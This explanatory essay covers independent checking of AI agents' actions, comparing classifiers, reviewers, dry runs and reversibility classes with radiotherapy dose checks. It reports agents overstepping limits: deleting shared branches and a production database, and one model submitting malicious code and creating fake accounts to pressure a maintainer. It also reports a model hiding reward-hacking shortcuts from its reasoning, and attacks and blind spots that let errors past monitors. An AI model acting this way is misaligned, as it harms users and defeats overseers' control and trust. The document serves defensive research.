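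Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks before and after these changes, and Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of the attacks with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on others that Anthropic never saw.

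An outside test produced much worse results. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests that varied in specificity and risk. The agent took 253 actions, and auto mode missed 115 of the 142 it should have blocked (81%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%).

Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier. It missed 70% of the unacceptable ones of those, which works out at 64 of 91. The other 51 unacceptable actions never reached it, presumably because most were edits inside the project folder. So even a perfect classifier would have missed more than a third of the unacceptable actions. The 81% is not a typical miss rate, because many of the requests were deliberately unclear and another AI model did most of the labelling, but it does suggest that 17% is too optimistic for vague requests.

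In Codex, a separate agent reviews only requests to go outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration based on OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer refused 7 of the other 720. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of these and stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% aren't necessarily false alarms, since users sometimes approve dangerous requests. On synthetic cases, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. Including attacks that delete or alter data lowers the prompt injection figure to 90.2%, though OpenAI's researchers thought many of those misses were not serious.

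Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection in both products, including tasks in a web browser. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded 19.0% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% with the reviewer, so the reviewer appears to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the check had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test did not cover safeguards built into either company's browser extension.

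These rates measure how often a second model catches errors on particular sets of cases, but not whether that model is independent of the agent it checks.

### Checking a whole plan

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, introduced Safiron, a model that examines an agent's whole plan before the first step. Real harmful plans are rare, so the researchers used a language model to write harmless plans and then insert risks. It did this by changing one step, replacing several, diverting the plan to a harmful ending, or adding a harmful detour before returning to the original last step. The researchers trained Safiron on about 20,000 examples.

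Huang and colleagues tested Safiron on a separate set of 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans, which eight other models had written and human experts had checked. They report its accuracy and the share of risky plans it found, but not its false-alarm rate, which can be calculated from those figures. Safiron judged 94.9% of the 1,672 plans correctly, or about 1,587. It found 653 of the risky plans, so it must have passed 934 harmless ones and flagged the other 67. The same calculation gives the other models' figures in the last column.

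| Model | Risky plans found | Harmless plans flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safiron | 97% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 31% |

GPT-5 caught the largest share of risky plans because it flagged almost every plan. Safiron did far better overall, but it had been trained on the same kinds of inserted risk that were in the test. If only 1% of plans were risky, about one in eight of the plans Safiron flagged would actually be risky. It also identified the correct type of risk for only 65% of the risky plans it caught, which could mislead a person trying to fix the plan.

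Huang and colleagues then tested Safiron on plans from two multi-agent systems. Two experts had inserted the risks into the plans by hand. When a second program converted the plans into a standard format, Safiron's accuracy was above 90%, though lower than in the main test.

### Checking one step at a time

Checking a plan can't catch problems that appear only after work begins, such as hidden instructions in a web page. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents TS-Guard, a model trained to check each action just before it runs. TS-Guard examines the user's request, everything the agent has done so far and the next proposed action. It judges whether the request is harmful, whether the action is connected to an attack, and whether the action is safe.

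The test steps came from three existing collections of agent tasks. AgentHarm contains harmful requests from users, while Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo contain prompt injections. The researchers also tested Safiron on these steps. The false-alarm rates below are again calculated from the published accuracy.

| Source of the steps | Unsafe steps TS-Guard found | Safe steps TS-Guard flagged | Unsafe steps Safiron found |
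|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentHarm | 97% | 46% | 32% |
| Agent Security Bench | 94% | 4% | 33% |
| AgentDojo | 89% | 7% | 56% |

Safiron did poorly on these tests, but it was designed to read complete plans, so the result mainly shows that a model that is good at one kind of check may not be good at another. TS-Guard's false-alarm rate was more than ten times as high on AgentHarm as on Agent Security Bench, a difference that a single overall accuracy figure would hide.

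TS-Guard can also label a step "controversial", which counts as an alarm in these figures. If the software blocked only steps labelled "unsafe", TS-Guard would catch 53% of the unsafe steps in AgentDojo instead of 89%. Someone has to decide how much doubt is enough to block a step, as with action levels in radiotherapy.

The response to an alarm also affects how many tasks an agent completes. With no check, an agent built on GPT-4o carried out 56% of the injected attacks in AgentDojo and completed 27% of users' tasks. When TS-Guard ended the session after an alarm, the agent carried out 1% of the attacks but completed only 21% of the tasks. When the agent instead received TS-Guard's explanation and could try again, it carried out about 1% of the attacks and completed 43% of the tasks. Each check took about 1.4 seconds.

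In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both misses and false alarms by changing the training data. Their examples include pairs with the same history but different next actions, one safe and one unsafe. A model can't use a suspicious web page earlier in the session to tell the two apart, because the page appears in both. The training also gives more weight to whichever group, safe or unsafe, the model is classifying less accurately.

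StepGuard classified 95.7% of the AgentDojo steps correctly, compared with 91.7% for TS-Guard and 93.9% for GPT-5.4. On AgentHarm it scored 73.8%, slightly below TS-Guard. When it guarded a working agent on two sets of tasks, successful attacks fell by 77% on average and the task completion rate fell by 2.8 percentage points.

Settings can change the false-alarm rate as much as training does. In a test of another system, *Parallax* (2026), the strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions and the default blocked none. The default sends types of action that often trigger false alarms to a language model instead of the classifier. Because the test included only 50 actions, the default's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

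### Running the action in a copy first

The command `make clean && make` usually removes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file, the Makefile, which could also contain instructions to delete the program's source code. A checker who reads only the command can't tell what it will delete.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, therefore built Caper, which runs the command before deciding whether to allow it:

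1. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox that contains the agent's files.
2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It records which files the command reads and changes, and any attempt to connect to the internet.
4. It reduces the record to a short report, which an AI model compares with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

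In one recorded case, an agent ran a script called `check-deps.py`, apparently to check which other software a project needed. The script read a file of passwords and tried to contact three internet addresses. Neither action was visible in the command, and Caper blocked it.

Caper also removes the risk that a command's effects will change after approval, because it runs the command only once and keeps the result it checked.

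Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On 682 coding tasks in which a careless agent could cause harm, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and 14.8–21.2% with the others. The gap was wider on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With Caper, 7.8% of these ended in harm, compared with 35.3–94.1% for the others. Each dangerous task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1% of the safe versions.

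The researchers built the second test themselves, and it contains exactly the kind of hidden damage that Caper can observe. The test is still good evidence that reading a command is not enough to detect such damage. The command was identical in each pair, and systems that judged only the text tended to block both or neither.

A dry run can also miss harmful effects. Caper can restore files, but it can't recall an email or a payment, so it keeps the network disconnected and can show only that the command tried to connect. A command may also set up something harmful to run later. Wu and colleagues tell the reviewing model to look for this, and not to treat a clean report as proof of safety.

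Where a real trial is impossible, a model can predict the effect instead. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to click "Purchase". A model first predicts the next page, and the agent can change its plan if that page shows an unintended charge. But the model may fail to predict an unusual fee. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, using predicted effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while using observed effects reduced both.

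### Mistakes by real agents

Anthropic's internal log of its agents' mistakes includes a case in which an agent deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, from a shared server because it had misunderstood an instruction. In Anthropic's adapted account of such a case, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the server, chooses some by matching a pattern in their names, and deletes them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

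In another case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works like a password, to an internal group of computers. A third agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic doesn't say what approval settings were on or what anyone saw before the agents acted, so people outside the company can't tell whether there was a check or, if so, which one failed.

The branch deletion would have been hard to catch by reading only the command. The command was valid and did what the agent intended, but the agent had misread a vague request. To stop the deletion, a checker would have had to compare its scope with the user's words, or ask the user.

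Anthropic describes in more detail three actions that auto mode stopped. After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and had prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The third had to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control. The danger was visible in the destination of the first action, the scale of the second and the role chosen in the third. Anthropic picked these examples to show the product working, so they don't indicate how often it works.

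### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Checking every file read as carefully as a bank transfer would take too long, so developers reserve the closest checks for actions that are hard to reverse or could do great harm. They need to judge reversibility and harm separately, because an action can do harm even if it is later reversed. For example, a company can refund a mistaken charge, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

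*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of agent action, from R0 for actions that only read information to R4 for those that can't be undone. R1 is for actions the user can reverse exactly, which requires a full record of the earlier state, permission to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. R2 is for actions that can be reversed except for a small difference the user accepts. Sending content to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Any action the software doesn't recognise is also R4. By default, the software asks for approval for actions in R2 and above.

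The sorting can be wrong before any check begins. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Many tools carry their own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When the researchers converted these labels to the five classes, they differed from the researchers' own classification for 118 of 481 tools (25%). For 20 tools, relying on the labels would have skipped an approval that the researchers' classification required, and for another 41 it would have added one.

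Their own classification isn't a reliable answer key either. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and agreed with 75 of them. He rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the original classification did, and six as easier. The AI model also made mistakes, such as rating a browser's search function as read-only although one of its options writes the results to a file.

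Some actions are reversible only in certain circumstances. The researchers list a particular reset command as a way to undo a Git commit, which saves a version of some code. In a test, the command did not fully restore the earlier state when the user was merging two versions. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase a colleague's later work. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the steps needed to reverse an action and shows them before approval, so a reviewer could notice that a step is missing or wouldn't work.

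Claude Code's rule for project files has a similar weakness. It lets edits run unreviewed because version history makes them easy to inspect, but that history doesn't include changes the user hasn't committed. Anthropic has partly fixed this by showing the classifier whether there is uncommitted work before a command that would discard it. An ordinary edit that overwrites such work still skips the classifier.

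Better sorting can catch more attacks while leaving the number of prompts almost unchanged. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded agent sessions and compared them with a simpler rule that asks before any action that changes something. Their rules would have stopped for approval at the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, while the simpler rule would have done so in 18. The 11 attacks it missed all involved visits to web pages, which can leak data through the address the agent requests. The simpler rule treated those visits as harmless reading and didn't prompt for approval. In the 1,209 harmless sessions, the two sets of rules produced almost the same number of prompts, at 1,904 and 1,895.

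## Whether one AI model can independently check another

Claude Code and Codex use a second AI model to review risky actions, but that model may repeat the agent's mistakes. Running the check in a new conversation prevents some of this, even if the checker is the same model as the agent. Mistakes that come from training are harder to avoid, because models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

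The four requirements for an independent dose calculation also apply to AI models. A different method means a different family of models, and separate data means training data that doesn't overlap. To verify inputs at their source, the checker needs to read the files, commands and logs themselves rather than relying on the agent's description of them. It must also have taken no part in the work. The table compares four possible checkers. A model's context is everything it is given when it answers, including the earlier conversation.

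| Checker | Method | Data | Inputs | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Same | Same | Everything the agent read and wrote | Prepared the action |
| Same model, fresh context | Same | Same | Whatever the developer supplies | No record of preparing the action |
| Another company's model | Different model, often of similar design | Much of the same public text | Whatever the developer supplies | Not involved |
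| Small fixed program | Written rules | No training data, but perhaps the same tables as the agent | Exact values, such as an account number | Not involved, unless the agent wrote it |

### The same model in the same conversation

The simplest way to check an agent's work is to ask the agent. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by asking models to fix faults from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and to rate whether each fix was correct. A model rated its fix in the same reply, in its next reply, or in a new conversation where the fix appeared in the user's message. SWE-bench's own tests showed which fixes worked.

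The researchers scored the ratings by the area under the ROC curve, on which a perfect checker gets 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next reply and 0.89 in the same reply. This means it ranked a faulty patch above a working one about 1 time in 100 in a new conversation and about 11 times in 100 in the same reply. Its score fell mainly because it rated its faulty patches more generously.

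Safety judgements changed too. The researchers planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch if they had written it earlier in the conversation. In a simulation where an agent could email confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 in the original one. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

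Simply telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, and letting it reason longer did not reliably help. The effect also largely disappeared when one model rated another's patches. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the conversation made them look like its own. A developer who tests a checker only on another model's work could therefore expect a score of 0.99 but get 0.89 when the checker rates its own work.

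These tasks were short and the prompts simple, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a session with hundreds of steps.

### The same model with a fresh context

In the SWE-bench test, moving the question to a new conversation almost eliminated the problem, although the model's method and training data stayed the same. A model that has written a faulty patch can often recognise the fault if it isn't continuing its own work. Developers can easily set up a new conversation for this.

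The score of 0.99 may be hard to match elsewhere, though, because SWE-bench's problems come from public code and GPT-5's training data may have included some of the correct fixes. A model that has learned something false about what a command deletes will probably make the same mistake in a new conversation.

A checking model may also prefer familiar writing, even in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues describe earlier studies in which models favoured their own text. One study attributed this to models giving higher scores to text they can easily predict, which includes their own. Another found a similar preference for text from related models.

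### Another company's model

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used results from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace, to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
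| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column assumes that each model picks at random among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people would probably also agree more often than random choice would produce. The developer still needs a checker that disagrees when the first model is wrong.

Some pairs of models agreed far more often than the average. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers found no public statement of a connection between the two. A developer who used one to check the other would be paying two companies for practically the same judgment.

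In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. This is weaker evidence of shared error because the human ratings are a matter of opinion.

The agreement figures don't directly show how many of an agent's errors a checker would miss. That also depends on how often the checker is wrong when the agent is. Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the checker would be wrong on 20% of the questions the agent got wrong, and would choose the agent's answer in a third of those cases:

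0.20 × 0.33 = 0.07, or 7% of the agent's errors approved

Now suppose the same questions are hard for both models. The checker is wrong on half of the questions the agent got wrong, and the two agree in 60% of those cases:

0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, or 30% of the agent's errors approved

The checker is still useful because it flags 70% of the errors in this example, but its miss rate is more than four times what a developer would calculate by assuming independence.

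When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A small, cheap model checking a stronger agent may therefore raise false alarms on work the agent does better than the checker could.

### Judges favour models that make similar mistakes

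Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

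In one study, nine models judged written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this is fair, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

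In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The preference for similar models also extended to models from other companies, so excluding checkers from the agent's own family would not remove it.

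The correlation Goel and colleagues found doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Causation is hard to test because there is no easy way to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing how good it is. All nine judges were open models released in 2024, so today's checkers may behave differently.

### Whether shared errors increase with capability

In both studies, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that, on Helm, two AI models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the estimate was about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing a basic design added 8.

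Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend.

These studies are not fully independent, because both use data from the HuggingFace leaderboard. The Helm and résumé results therefore matter as separate support. Another possible explanation for the shared "errors" is that some of them are correct answers. If an answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

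The trend also comes from models that are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from running commands. The closest evidence on agents' own work is the experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which programs written by coding agents failed together almost four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. This shows that shared errors also occur in practical tasks, but not that they increase as models become more capable.

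Fewer errors may get through overall even if the checker misses a larger share of them. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 30% of tasks and the checker misses 20% of those mistakes, so 6% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. A better agent makes mistakes in 10% of tasks, but its checker misses 40% of them because the two models are more alike, so 4% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. A developer who looked only at the final error rate might not notice that the check had become less effective.

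A developer can find out how much a checker adds by testing it on the agent's real mistakes, as a hospital can with a new check. The test needs to present the work exactly as the checker will see it in use, because the SWE-bench results changed depending on the conversation.

### Checkers that rely on the agent's account

A checker from a different company can still repeat the agent's mistake if it works from the agent's description of events. Similarly, a physicist who copies a wrong wedge entry from the plan will calculate the wrong dose, whatever program they use.

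An agent's report can leave out information that a checker needs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, these two models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as missing files, than GPT-6 Astra did in two tests, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions, but a checker that relies on the reports still depends on the agent following those instructions.

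For example, a user asks an agent to check twelve months of accounts. The agent can't open the file for March, checks the other eleven and reports that the accounts balance. A second model that reads only the report can't tell that March was skipped. The software's log of the agent's commands would show the failed attempt to open the file.

Some checkers read the agent's written reasoning as well as its final report. This reasoning can reveal a great deal, but training can change what a model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

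*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more figures from the report. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so the figures don't show how often current products hide shortcuts.

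If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46. A checker that read only the reasoning could then have found at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

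Google could detect the unmentioned shortcuts because the solutions contained other signs of them. A checker needs the same kind of direct evidence. The model's reasoning is still useful, since almost nine in ten of its shortcuts were originally mentioned in it. A checker could block an action because of an admission in the reasoning, but never allow one because of a reassuring explanation. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so it avoids false reassurance but also misses any admissions. A separate program that can block actions but not approve them could look for those admissions.

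### A model that called its own attack harmful

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggests that asking a separate question can be useful even when the checker is the same model. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests were deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations.

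AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though nobody was harmed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. During the task, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

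This supports asking about an action separately before it runs. The model could judge the action correctly but did not act on that judgement, so a program that asked the question and blocked the action after an unfavourable answer might have prevented the attack. In the SWE-bench results, the model also judged an action better outside the conversation that produced it.

But the researchers already knew which action to ask about. A checker in real use would have to find the attack among many ordinary steps, and opening an account or submitting code can look routine on its own. Asking directly about harm to real people also draws the model's attention to the danger. To use such a question as a check, a developer would need to know how often the model calls a harmless action harmful.

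A checker that reads the agent's argument that the people are simulated may accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Asking the model a separate question works only if it answers honestly, and Khullar and colleagues note a long-standing concern that copies of a model might deliberately cover for one another. Mythos 5's answers are some evidence against this in one situation, but a more capable model could behave differently if it recognised that its answer would decide whether the action went ahead.

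### A small fixed program

A fixed program can avoid most of these problems if the question is simple enough. For example, before an agent pays a supplier, a short program could compare the account number with the company's approved list and the amount with the original invoice. The program uses a different method from the agent, has no training data, and the agent's explanations can't change its result. A person can also read the whole program, as a physicist can follow a hand calculation.

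The experiments on shared errors relied on fixed checks of this kind. SWE-bench's tests determined which patches worked, and answer keys determined which multiple-choice answers were wrong. When developers have such a test, they can use it instead of asking a model to predict the result.

However, a fixed program can lose its independence. If it takes the invoice total from a form that the agent filled in, it will repeat any error on the form. If the agent wrote the program or can edit the approved list, a mistake by the agent could change the check too.

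Its coverage is also narrow, as the study of security rules in CLAUDE.md files showed. A program could have stopped the agent that deleted branches from a shared server, but it couldn't have determined whether the user wanted them deleted. A checker has to interpret the user's request to determine that, and a second model may misread it in the same way as the agent.

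## How far the radiotherapy model carries over to agents

A hospital that recalculates each patient's dose can catch a doubled dose before treatment. If an agent's action resembles a treatment plan in the ways that make this possible, an independent check should catch an agent's serious errors too. That argument has five premises:

1. The act is fully specified before it happens.
2. There is time to check it.
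3. Someone can work out the correct answer another way.
4. Most errors are accidental.
5. The checker can stop the act.

Conventional radiotherapy satisfies all five fairly well. Agents satisfy them for some actions and not for others.

### Whether the action is fully specified

A proposed action gives the exact command, but the effect also depends on the state of the computer or website when the command runs. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent working out where to click on the Forbes homepage. Meanwhile, an advertisement loads over the intended spot, so the click opens the advertisement instead.

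Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Let Bind(a, s) be the button, file or price that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If the page is in state s_c when the agent looks at it and s_u when the action runs, the problem occurs when:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

A change to the page is harmless as long as the action still refers to the same thing. Harmful changes don't always alter the layout. For example, a price can rise while the "Buy" button stays where it was. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents and found the problem widespread. They propose software that records changes to the page while the agent is planning, checks the record just before the action, and aborts if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the gap between the last check and the action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

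*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining the check and the action in a single tool, so that the agent can't pause between them. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this and two other defences together reduced the rate of flaws caused by such a gap from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks, which left two-thirds of them in place.

Open-ended tasks are a bigger difficulty. "Improve our website" doesn't specify any action, and an agent may choose each command only after seeing the result of the previous one, so a checker can examine commands as they come but has no complete plan to review. But a second check never covered the whole of a radiotherapy decision either. Recalculating the dose doesn't show whether radiation was the right treatment. For the website, a program could confirm that every page still loads and that a test payment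 goes through, but someone would still have to judge whether the site was better.

### Checking a plan while the patient lies on the table

Radiotherapy plans can go out of date too, because organs move and tumours shrink over weeks of treatment. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff remake the plan at each session while the patient lies on the treatment table, so they have minutes to check it instead of days.

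*CBCT-Based Online Adaptive, Ultra-Hypofractionated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* describes a session on the Ethos, a treatment machine built for online adaptive radiotherapy. The machine takes a new CT scan, and an AI program outlines the organs. An oncologist reviews the outlines and corrects them if necessary. The software then offers two plans, the original recalculated for that day's anatomy and a new one optimised for it. An independent verification follows.

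Staff can't measure the new plan on a phantom before treatment, because the patient is lying where the phantom would go. The oncologist's review and the recalculation are still possible. Software can also compare the new plan with the approved original, including the beam angles and the time the beam is on, and a physicist can review the differences. After the session, staff can study the machine's logs or deliver the plan to a phantom.

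Sessions are short but long enough to allow checking. Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer*, analysed 1,366 sessions at a German hospital. After two improvements to the process, patients spent a median of 23 minutes in the room, and imaging and reviewing outlines took about 10 minutes of that. MRI-guided treatment takes longer. In *Quantifying the dosimetric impact of online daily adaptation for MR-guided RT*, cervical cancer sessions took a median of 65 minutes, including 19 for planning and plan checks.

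The recalculation is now a small part of this. At Townsville University Hospital in Australia, a new program gives its results within about a minute, according to *Evaluation of ThinkQA (v2.0.1.11) as an online secondary dose check* (Brodmann and Baines, 2026). The old program compared the dose at one point per beam. If the two programs' doses differed too much, staff chose another point and tried again, which often took up to 10 minutes. Moving the point can be justified, since the dose may change steeply there, but choosing points until two programs agree also makes it easier to overlook a real error.

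Malygina and colleagues note that a slow check can also make the plan fit less well, because the patient's organs are more likely to move during a longer wait. Agents have the same problem when a web page changes while a checker is examining a proposed click.

### What supports the faster checks

There is better evidence that adapted plans are usually sound than that the remaining checks would catch a bad one. In *Do we need patient‐specific QA for adaptively generated plans?*, Zhao, Stanley and colleagues (2022) measured 16 patients' plans on phantoms after treatment. All 96 measurements with a small detector and all 48 with a detector array passed. The recalculation program passed all 48 plans it was given, but because the sample contained no bad plans, the study couldn't test whether the program would find one. Only 80 of the 96 plans were adapted, so the true failure rate for adapted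 plans could still plausibly be about 4%.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Treatment plan prescreening for patient-specific quality assurance measurements*, used a program to recalculate 207 conventional plans at a cancer centre in Beijing, 14 of which had failed a phantom measurement. The program flagged all 14, along with 54 of the 193 plans that had passed. The researchers had set the alarm limit to catch all 14, so this result partly reflects their choice of limit. In a month's trial on 110 new plans, the program flagged 33, including the only one that failed measurement, but one failure is too few to estimate a detection rate.

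The choice of action level matters more when a patient is waiting. Brodmann and Baines applied two limits to 226 adapted sessions. In the high-dose region, 93% passed at 3% and 2 millimetres, but only 25% passed at 2% and 2 millimetres. All these plans had passed film measurements, so by that standard the tighter limit would have raised a false alarm in three out of four sessions. Staff who had to investigate alarms at most sessions would soon stop taking them seriously.

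Hospitals make up for some of the lost measurements by testing the whole system in advance. Snyder, St‐Aubin and colleagues (2020), in *Commissioning of a 1.5T Elekta Unity MR‐linac*, report that adapted plans on a new MRI-guided machine at the University of Iowa came within 0.4% of the calculated dose. Niedling, Schindhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a phantom‐based end‐to‐end QA workflow for online adaptive radiotherapy*, put a model pelvis through an adaptive session as if it were a patient, then replaced it with a detector and delivered the plan. The test caught a 3% change in monitor units and a 3-millimetre shift in position, but not a 1% change in monitor units or a 1-degree rotation. The AI didn't outline the model pelvis reliably, so the researchers corrected the outlines by hand. The test therefore gives little reassurance about the AI's outlines, which the oncologist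 has to review while the patient waits.

Losing the phantom measurement matters less than it might seem, because it missed many bad plans in the audit data. *Validation of a patient‐specific quality assurance tool for offline analysis* points out that the measurement also can't reveal problems that arise during treatment, such as a change in the patient's anatomy.

### Seconds instead of days

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which handles bookings for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, said it took 9 seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so a single call could delete both, and the hosting company's system required no confirmation. The AI Incident Database (2026) includes a report that the incident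 ended well, thanks to the hosting company's help.

The time for a second check was before the deletion began, so the fact that the deletion took only 9 seconds does not show that agents act too fast for such checks. No patient was waiting on a treatment table. A program could have spent a minute listing what the call would delete, including the backups, and the agent's task would have finished a minute later.

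Time is a constraint for a smaller group of actions, such as using a one-time login code or accepting a quoted price before it expires. The number of actions also matters, because a minute's delay for every file an agent reads would make the agent too slow to be useful. Adaptive radiotherapy suggests a way to divide the checking: a fast calculation every time, thorough testing of the system beforehand, and a closer look at a sample of finished work.

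### Checking a proof too long to read

Many of an agent's actions, such as replying to an angry customer, have no correct answer that someone could calculate separately. Mathematics seems to be at the other extreme, because a computer can check every step of a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a program called the kernel checks them.

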